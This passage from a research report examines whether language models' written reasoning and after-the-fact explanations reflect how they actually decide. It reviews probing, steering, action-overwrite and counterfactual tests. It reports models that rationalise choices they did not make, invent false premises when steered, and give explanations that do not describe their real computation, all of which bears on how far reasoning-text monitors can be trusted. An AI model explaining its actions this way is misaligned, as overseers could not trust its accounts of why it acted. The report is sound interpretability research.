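Cell B is harder to interpret. If the reasoning-first model rose to about 35% when it had to act at once, the written text would be causing most of its failures. If it stayed near 11%, training might have made it worse at choosing actions, or it might not be used to acting without text. Reasoning dropout avoids this ambiguity by giving the model practice at acting both with and without text.

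For cell E, a score near 29% would suggest that the format or the extra words caused the drop, while a score near 35% would suggest that the reasoning itself did. Shuffling the rationales in the separate task would test the gain to 41.3% in the same way. Shuffled text still contains useful words such as "doorway", so another version of the test should swap whole explanations between scenes. Each model also needs several training runs, because some of the differences are only a few points.

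In *FANTASYVLN*, Zuo, Mu and colleagues (2026) filled in part of such a grid for a different navigator. They trained models to act both directly and after reasoning, then ran each model both ways on long routes with several goals. A model that reasoned by predicting compressed images of what it would see next reached 11.19% of the individual goals when it acted directly and 7.34% when it generated the predictions first. A model trained without reasoning reached 2.01%. Training on the predictions therefore seems to have improved navigation, although generating them at run time seems to have made it worse.

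The direction of written reasoning's effect is unclear. One table gives 8.26% with the text and 6.06% without it, but another gives 8.26% for the same training in what appears to be a test without text. The models completed too few routes to resolve this. The best one finished only 2.44%, which appears to be five successes in about 205 attempts.

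## When the reasoning comes first but the choice is already made

A rationale has to come before an action to influence it, but coming first is not enough. When a think-then-act robot starts to write its reasoning, it has already processed the instruction and the image of the exit sign, and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt may already make a left turn nearly certain. In that case, the robot would write a few sentences about the sign and turn left, but it would also have turned left after almost any other reasoning it was likely to write.

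This is pre-commitment. Write z for the hidden state before the first word, r for the rationale and d for the decision. The early state can reach the decision directly, through the text, or both ways at once:

z → d, or z → r → d.

If z acts directly, the text has no effect on the turn. If z acts through the text, editing the text would change the turn, even though someone who could read z would predict it perfectly. Most experiments on pre-commitment are good at detecting z but much worse at distinguishing these two cases.

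### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a hidden state. To build one for tool calls, a researcher saves the hidden state h at the same position in many runs, labels each with what the model went on to do, and fits weights w so that

probability of a tool call = σ(w · h), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Probes are usually scored on new cases by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the action. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting the topic of the request instead of a choice.

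Steering changes the hidden state and so tests for an effect. The researcher averages the hidden states that preceded each kind of action, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before tool calls and (1, 1) before other replies. Then v, the difference between these averages, would be (2, 0), and adding it would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. If adding v flips the action, the direction can influence the action. But adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model, so the test needs a control that adds an unrelated vector of similar size. The position also matters, because adding v at the final tokens can change the action without affecting any earlier decision.

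### Tool calls that a probe predicts before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools and had to decide whether to call one. Some cases came from When2Call, a benchmark where the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The rest came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and included both simple solvable requests and requests that none of the tools fitted.

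The probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks before the first word of reasoning, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. The score dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the decision changed during the reasoning or the early prediction was wrong.

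The researchers then steered 100 new cases in each direction. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.

| Model and benchmark | Call to no call | No call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The abstract gives the range as 7–79%.) A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation sizes, flipped no decisions, so general disruption does not explain these results.

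These flips are weaker evidence about timing. The researchers computed the direction from states before the reasoning, but they added it while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it generated. The push could therefore have flipped a decision by acting on the reasoning or on the call itself. With reasoning switched off, the same push flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions, which suggests that the reasoning played some part. That comparison isn't conclusive, because reasoning makes the output longer and gives the push more tokens to act on.

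In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model also noted that the tool didn't match the request, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 responses that had flipped towards a tool call. Of these, 108 contained invented support, such as a default value or an intention the user hadn't expressed, and another 48 acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Together, these two kinds of rationalisation accounted for 97% of the agreed cases. Among the 88 agreed cases that flipped away from a call, only 4 fell into either category. The others mostly wavered or hedged at length, or argued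 smoothly for the new decision.

The 97% is partly a product of the task. In these cases the model had originally not called a tool, many times because no tool fitted or information was missing, and a model that calls a tool anyway has to put something in the arguments. The figure also comes from models that were steered, and steering can't measure how often a model rationalises an early choice in ordinary use.

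### Tasks that need the reasoning and tasks that do not

Pre-commitment should be most common where a model doesn't need the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. They answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a set of premises.

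The probe read the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Separately, the researchers took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, first with an ellipsis and then with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. These are averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by contrary text |
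|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 6% | 32% |

On tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model began reasoning. It did much worse on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues take as a sign that the models work out the answer while writing. The results for individual models fit this explanation less well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic task, 24 points, and also had the highest probe score there, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest probe score, so a poor score may sometimes mean only that the model is guessing.

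In the anachronism results, the answer could be read before the reasoning was written and usually stayed the same when the reasoning was removed, but contrary reasoning changed it in about two-thirds of cases. So a choice can be "already made" in the sense that the model's own text would not have changed it, even though a different text would. By the definition used throughout this report, the text is still causally upstream of such an answer.

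Cox and colleagues also steered the models towards wrong answers. In an example about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", the model wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the answer that fitted this invented premise. In another example, the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were.

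In the limes case, the researchers again applied the push at every token after the prompt. They acknowledge that it may therefore have acted directly on the word "no", although the result looks like a decision that bypassed the text. Stopping the push just before the answer would separate the two explanations. As a control, they used random directions of equal length, at right angles to the probe's. These flipped fewer answers in every case, but still a substantial number, and at high strengths the rate levelled off near 50%, which is what random guessing would produce.

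The model also didn't usually invent premises that supported its answer, and much of the steered text was incoherent. In a random sample of 200 flipped responses, a judge model labelled 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those, 47 as being like the Messi example, and 40 as being like the limes example.

In GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason, steering changed barely more answers than the random control did. This held even on anachronisms, where the probe score was above 0.9. Steering did flip answers in the reasoning models that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested, so training in reasoning can't fully explain the GPT-OSS-20B result.

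Other work finds the same dependence on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measured how far a probe that predicts the final answer runs ahead of a monitor that sees only the text. For the reasoning model R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, whose questions mainly require recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that on easy tasks models reached the right answer despite damaged reasoning, but on hard tasks they followed the written reasoning even when it was wrong. The anachronism result is an exception, since those models followed contrary text on a task where they hardly needed written reasoning.

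### What a probe may detect instead of a decision

If a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and a probe predicts "refund" from the model's hidden state, the probe may be detecting the model's choice or just that the message is about a broken kettle.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states for each tool and predicted the tool for a new request from the closest average. A separate text encoder that received only the request predicted the labelled tool about as well, so the hidden-state predictions could have reflected the request's topic rather than the model's choice. To separate the two, they shuffled the list of tools, which leaves the request unchanged but sometimes changes the model's selection. For Gemma 3 4B, the prediction matched the selection made under the same order 172 times and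 the selection made under the other order 75 times, so the hidden states did contain some information about the choice. For Qwen 3 4B, the prediction matched each selection 76 times.

Their steering results are stronger. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 held-out pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random directions switched no more than three pairs. The researchers added the difference only at the last token of the prompt, so it couldn't act directly on later tokens.

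But these models wrote no reasoning, because the prompt ended with the opening of the call and the next word was the tool's name. At the last layer, the push worked much like raising the score of the name's first token, so it could never switch a call between get_weather and get_news, which begin with the same token. In middle layers the push did more than raise that score, so part of the choice existed before the model had turned it into a word. The experiment shows that a hidden state can hold a tool choice that researchers can change, but it did not test whether such a choice would survive several paragraphs of reasoning.

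A probe can also detect a fact that the model fails to act on. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needed a tool to solve a task. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models, yet the same models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without a tool.

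Hidden states are also harder to interpret during the reasoning, because a model about to write "left" must have a hidden state that leads to that word, whatever it finally does. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in the conclusion, their probe identified that answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance level. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

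They then trained separate probes to predict the next name and the final answer from positions just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. The first was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. Someone using an ordinary answer probe as the model was about to write a name could easily have mistaken that name for the model's decision.

Han and colleagues also report the opposite result for Qwen3-8B reasoning about MMLU questions. Even before the model had referred to any option, a probe could read its final answer more easily than the next option it would mention. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually gave the model's own answer and seldom the correct one. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

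The coming-word explanation applies to Wu and colleagues' last-layer readings, where the tool's name came next. It poorly explains how a probe can predict a tool call before the first word of a long passage of reasoning, because that word has nothing to do with the tool.

### How far the text still moves the action

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Okcu and colleagues, who studied GPT-OSS-20B as a grid-world agent choosing among four moves. In 396 pairs, they combined the map from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that map. This was true whether they borrowed the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

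The tested edits to hidden states near the end of the reasoning affected this agent's move far less than the text did. Editing along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction.

A second experiment measured how this control varies with the model's confidence. The researchers inserted one sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct. In 201 cases, that move differed from the one the model finally made. Among these, the model's preference always switched if the probability of its final move had been below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if it had been 0.95 or above. The correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42, or about −0.18 after allowing for position in the text. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

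The inserted sentence stated a conclusion, so some of the switching may be copying. The model also had no chance to reason further and reject that conclusion. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a choice that is final before the first word. Without any edits, the average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through.

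Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a sharper change on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer, and looked for the largest single jump in confidence. The jump typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for one Gemma model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. They excluded questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so the jump marks where the reasoning stops affecting the answer on questions where it had an effect earlier.

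They then altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. Altering the later numbers left the decisive earlier sentences intact, which would help keep the answer the same. The sentences after the boundary often included checks of the answer or doubts about it, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that they made almost no difference.

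### Measuring influence by degree

These findings suggest a procedure that needs only the ability to interrupt the model and edit its text.

1. Force an action before the first word and record the probability of each option. Repeat this after each sentence of the model's own reasoning, leaving out replies that continue to reason instead of answering.
2. At several of these points, insert or substitute reasons for a different action, without stating the conclusion, and force an action again. Do the same with a neutral sentence of similar length.
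3. Repeat the edits but let the model finish its reasoning, to see whether it recovers.
4. Run all of this on easy and hard cases, and report them separately.

The first step shows how much the model's own text changed the preference. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the point on the resulting curve where the model can first give the correct answer from the point where the answer stays correct at every later check. For actions, the corresponding points are where the eventual choice first takes the lead and where it takes the lead for good.

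The anachronism task showed that the text can influence the answer even when the curve is flat, so the second step is necessary. The text may also be true when the curve is flat, since an accurate explanation need not influence the answer. A steep curve doesn't show that the text is accurate either, because *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found reasoning that steered some models towards an answer without acknowledging the cue behind it.

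Forcing a model to act early can give misleading results if it has never practised acting without reasoning. Accidentally cutting its reasoning short can also mislead. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, extended reasoning seemed to reduce the error, but most of the apparent improvement came from runs that hit the limit before answering. The improvement disappeared when the limit was 4,096 tokens.

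If the tester can also read hidden states, a probe may detect an early preference with less computation than repeated forced answers. The tester should compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the request and with a probe for the next word. Steering tests should use a random direction as a control, and the steering should stop before the action.

For the robot at the junction, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

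| Point in the reasoning | Probability of left, own text | Probability of left, after a reason to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Halfway | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| End | 0.98 | 0.85 |

An assessor could report that the robot favored left before it wrote anything, that its own reasoning raised the probability of choosing left by 0.18, and that a contrary reason lowered that probability by 0.50 at the start but only 0.13 at the end.

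## Testing whether an explanation given afterwards is accurate

A robot that prints "turn left" and then "because the exit sign points left" may be giving the true reason for its decision, even though it generated the explanation too late to influence the turn.

While it writes the explanation, the model can still read the cached states of the position from which it predicted "left". It can also process the input again with the same weights to work out what it would have done without the sign.

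The model can also infer a plausible reason from the visible input and action alone, as an outside observer would. Anyone who sees a sign pointing left and a robot turning left would guess that the sign was the reason, and would usually be right. The guess fails when the real cause is unusual. For example, if the robot turned left because it tends to pick whichever direction its prompt lists first, an observer would still cite the sign.

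*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the "privileged access hypothesis", the idea that a model can draw on internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. An explanation can be accurate without such access, so a tester has to check for accuracy and privileged access separately.

### Replacing the action

In an action overwrite test, the tester lets the model choose an action, replaces it in the text with a different one, and then has the model explain the replacement. The tester counts how often the model defends the action it didn't choose. In a left-to-right model, the cache entries from before the action stay the same, so information about the original choice is still available. Steering changes the hidden states too, and it led some of the models that Cox and colleagues tested to invent premises.

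Suppose a tester runs the exit-sign robot at 200 junctions and swaps "left" and "right" every time. In one baseline, the robot explains its own unaltered turns. In the other, a second model receives the same input and the swapped turn, and explains the turn as its own choice. All the numbers here are invented.

| Explanation | Robot, own turn | Robot, swapped turn | Second model, swapped turn |
|---|---|---|---|
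| Defends the printed turn | 190 | 150 | 152 |
| Objects to it or supports the other turn | 6 | 40 | 38 |
| Too vague to classify | 4 | 10 | 10 |

When the tester changed the robot's turn, the robot defended the turn it hadn't chosen in 75% of cases and objected in 20%. It objected in 3% of cases when the tester didn't change the turn. But the second model, which had no stored states from the robot's decision, objected almost as often as the robot. The robot's objections may therefore come from the visible scene, since a right turn under a sign that points left looks wrong even without those states.

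The 75% means that the robot will usually argue for whichever turn is on the page, so an explanation that supports the turn is weak evidence of why the robot made it. The figure is not the share of the robot's ordinary explanations that are false. Near-ties need separate treatment because, if the robot gave left a probability of 52% and right 48%, another random draw could have produced the swapped turn, and defending it would be less surprising.

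Psychologists have found similar behaviour in people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts two well-known studies. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The rightmost pair was almost four times as popular as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people cited differences between the pairs. Johansson and colleagues (2005) had people choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave confident reasons for choices they had never made, an effect known as choice blindness. In Wu's own version, 50 people compared chatbot replies and missed 91% of 200 swaps. Some of them still gave reasons that fitted the reply they had originally picked, so failing to notice a swap doesn't prove the original reason is lost.

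### Overwrite tests on language models

Wu also tested 15 language models. Each chose the better of two replies and gave its reasons, and the next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other reply. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

However, each model's original answer was still in the conversation, so the model could find the error by rereading. When the first answer was only a letter with no reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A full overwrite would also replace the letter, so these rates may understate how often the models would defend an overwritten action. The wording of the request also matters. When a message described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice in 91.4% of cases.

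*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model. A tester could therefore run the overwrite test with both attributions.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a cleaner case. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every branch had the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no branch contained a secret choice of its own. Once the model had named an option, its later preference matched that option in about 99% of branches, and its explanations supported it. Those explanations therefore can't have reported a choice that already existed. When the researchers put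 a secret choice and a reason for it in the context beforehand, the model did recover that reason.

Other evidence suggests that models can consult their earlier states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey forced an unrelated word into the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model typically said it was an accident.

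Lindsey then added a vector representing the forced word to the model's hidden states from before the reply. This made the model claim more often that it had meant to say the word. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect, so the model's judgement must have depended partly on its earlier states. But the model made up a story about why the word had come to mind, when the real cause was the experiment. A model can therefore use its stored states to judge whether an output was its own and still give a false reason for it.

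This ability is unreliable. When Lindsey asked directly about injected concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named them in only about 20% of trials, even at the best settings. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and found that the models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

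A model can sometimes spot inserted text without access to its internal states. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used a prompt saying that researchers might have written the start of the model's response and listing clues, such as an abrupt change of style. An outside reader could use the same clues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead asked eight models for an immediate verdict with no written analysis, but a model could still recognise an unfamiliar style that way. Both kinds of test need a second model as a baseline.

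### Changing the input

Overwriting an action shows how the model explains actions in general, but not whether it was right about the exit sign. A counterfactual test checks this by changing a feature of the input. If removing the sign changes the turn, an accurate explanation should mention the sign.

In the simplest version of the test, the tester inserts a word into the input and records whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions the word. The score is the share of decision-changing words that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input in every explanation.

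The correlational version closes this loophole by also counting words that made no difference. The score is

corr(M, I),

where M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and I is the word's effect on the decision. The original version measures I as half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. If a word lowers "left" from 90% to 60% and raises "right" from 10% to 40%, then I is 0.3. Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version in their March 2025 study. They set I to 1 if the top choice changes and 0 otherwise, so the tester doesn't need access to the probabilities.

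Here is an invented example of the simpler version with 100 inserted words.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 12 | 8 |
| Decision unchanged | 16 | 64 |

The correlation is

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) ≈ 0.36.

The explanations mention 60% of the inserted words that changed the decision and 20% of those that didn't. A model that mentioned 60% of all inserted words at random would get the same score on the simplest test, which counts only the words that changed the decision. But the correlation between whether a word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it would be zero.

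Siegel and colleagues ran 20,000 such insertions on each of three sets of commonsense questions, using models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Larger models had the advantage within each family too. Among the Qwen 2.5 models that explained after answering, the larger ones mentioned more of the words that mattered and fewer of those that didn't.

Differences in the length of explanations made it harder to compare kinds of training. Models trained to follow instructions scored better than models that had only been pretrained on one dataset and worse on another. The pretrained models copied the length of the human explanations in their prompts, and longer explanations mentioned more of the words that influenced the answer and more of those that didn't. Asking for a "comprehensive" explanation can therefore identify more real causes, but it also adds more irrelevant ones. Siegel and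 colleagues found little evidence that instruction training improved this trade-off for models of similar size.

These tests miss several things:

- Redundant reasons. If an exit sign and an arrow on the floor both point left, removing either one leaves the turn unchanged, although both may matter.
- Meaning. Software that searches for the inserted word misses synonyms, and it counts "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention of the colour.
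- Other parts of the input. Siegel and colleagues inserted only adjectives and adverbs, one at a time.
- The logic of the explanation. An incoherent sentence passes if it contains the right word.

A model can also score highly without any access to the decision it is explaining. Siegel and colleagues point out that if a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will use it and a plausible explanation will describe it. They suggest testing on problems that have several reasonable solutions, or that give the model an incentive to hide the one it used.

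Researchers can check an explanation more fully when they have planted the cause themselves. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning that led a model to leave an expected item out of its answer, then asked the model to explain the omission. In one example, a model left Einstein out of an answer about the twentieth century and explained that most of his work was earlier. Without the inserted reasoning, it had named Einstein in about 99% of its answers. An accurate explanation would have cited the concern raised in the inserted reasoning.

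### Comparing the model with an outside observer

The observer baseline tests whether a model's explanation is more useful for predicting its behaviour on new inputs than an explanation from another model that saw only the input and output.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage for the model's own explanations. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A separate predictor model then guessed the first model's answer to a similar record, with and without its explanation of the first answer. They scored the explanation by the share of the predictor's errors that it removed:

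gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 35.6%. Gains across all 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. In all five families, the gain was larger with the model's own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Gemma 3 models, the gain was 35.0% with their own explanations and 33.2% with another model's. Another model's explanations therefore gave most of the same benefit.

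Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and an explanation that came first could have shaped the answer. The remaining advantage is therefore not clear evidence about explanations written afterwards. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong guess. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

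Training can improve these explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answers would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". Qwen predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83.4% of cases after this training, compared with 8.9% without it. Llama, after the same training, predicted Qwen's behaviour exactly in 58.1% of cases. Qwen's advantage over Llama does not have to come from remembering the decision, because part of the task is to state the answer Qwen would give without the hint, and Qwen can do that by answering the question again.

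In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that such training can produce explanations that follow the model's current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how it behaved before training, while penalising changes in its behaviour. Some of its behaviour changed anyway, and where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This effect disappeared without the penalty.

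They also copied hidden states between pairs of inputs and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the model's answers and explanations drew on the same internal states. However, the explanation prompt contained the original question, so the model could have recomputed those states instead of retrieving a stored decision.

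Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on more varied behaviour. Their software looked for odd responses to real user prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function with parameters named "max" and "min". After the software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

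They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. After this training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They also trained models to write open-ended explanations. On new cases, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

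*Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models. The positive results from training mostly concern a single kind of planted cue or a narrow choice of answers, so they are weak evidence that a deployed robot has special knowledge of its own decisions. An assessor should assume that the robot's explanation is no more accurate than an outsider's until a test shows otherwise.

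Even accurate predictions don't show that an explanation describes the right process. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation mentions both numbers and predicts correct answers to similar sums, so it could pass a counterfactual test and help an observer, but it doesn't describe how the model computed the answer.

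### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how knowing the answer affects the reasoning a model writes for it. Developers use reverse chain-of-thought generation to make training data when they have questions and good answers but no reasoning. The reasoning labels for Aux-Think came from a similar process.

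The researchers measured the answer's influence, which they call anchoring, at three levels. Q stands for the question, A for the answer and R for the reasoning.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. The measure excludes words already in the question and gives more weight to rarer words.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token:

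average over t of [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 2 bits without the answer and 1.5 bits with it, that token contributes 0.5.

*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much the reasoning helps the model predict the answer. If the reasoning raises the answer's average log probability per token from −2 bits to −1.2 bits, the score is 0.8/2, or 0.4.

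They applied these measures to reasoning that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote for 5,000 questions under each of several prompts. The scores below are rescaled against reference texts, and a lower score means the answer influenced the reasoning less.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer, no restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
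| The same, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline the types of step first, then write | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but increased the answer's influence on the choice of each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to how people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of it more. On their account, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the token probabilities without examining the model's hidden states. Their prompt told the model not to reveal the answer, which is different from telling it to ignore the answer. Neither instruction removes the answer from the model's input, so the model can still attend to it when generating later tokens.

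The outline worked better. The model first listed abstract steps such as "plan", "retrieve" and "infer", without their results, and then wrote the reasoning from that list. This reduced the answer's influence but didn't eliminate it, because the model could still read the answer at both stages.

An explanation with high anchoring can still be accurate. A sound derivation also makes its answer easier to predict, and an accurate explanation of a left turn should depend on the robot having turned left. The greater danger is in training, because the new model has to reason without the answer. After training on the unrestricted reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. With the outline method, it fell to 40.0%, or to 44.2% when a specially trained model wrote the reasoning. The training questions contained little comparable mathematics, which probably explains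 part of the fall under every method.

### What an assessor may write

An assessor can turn each result into a limited statement about the explanations.

| Test | If the explanations pass | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action overwrite | "The model objects to replaced actions more often than an outside model does, so it probably uses information from its original decision. Its stated reasons may still be wrong." | "The model defends actions it did not choose. Its support for an action is weak evidence of why it acted, though a given explanation may be true." |
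| Counterfactual | "For the kinds of change tested, the explanations tend to mention what affects the decision." | "The explanations omit features that change the decision, or cite features that don't. They should not be used alone to find the cause of an error." |
| Observer baseline | "The explanations predict new behaviour better than an outside model's explanations do." | "The explanations may be accurate, but an outside model's would be just as useful." |
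| Anchoring | "Knowing the action had little measurable influence on how the model wrote its reasoning." | "The model wrote the reasoning towards a known action. It is not a record of how the model reached that action." |

An assessor with the overwrite and counterfactual results for the invented robot could write that it defended a swapped turn in 150 of 200 cases and objected in 40, only two more than an outside model did. Its explanations mentioned 60% of the inserted words that changed its turn and 20% of those that didn't. The explanations are therefore useful for suggesting causes, but an investigator should confirm each one by changing the input and rerunning the robot.
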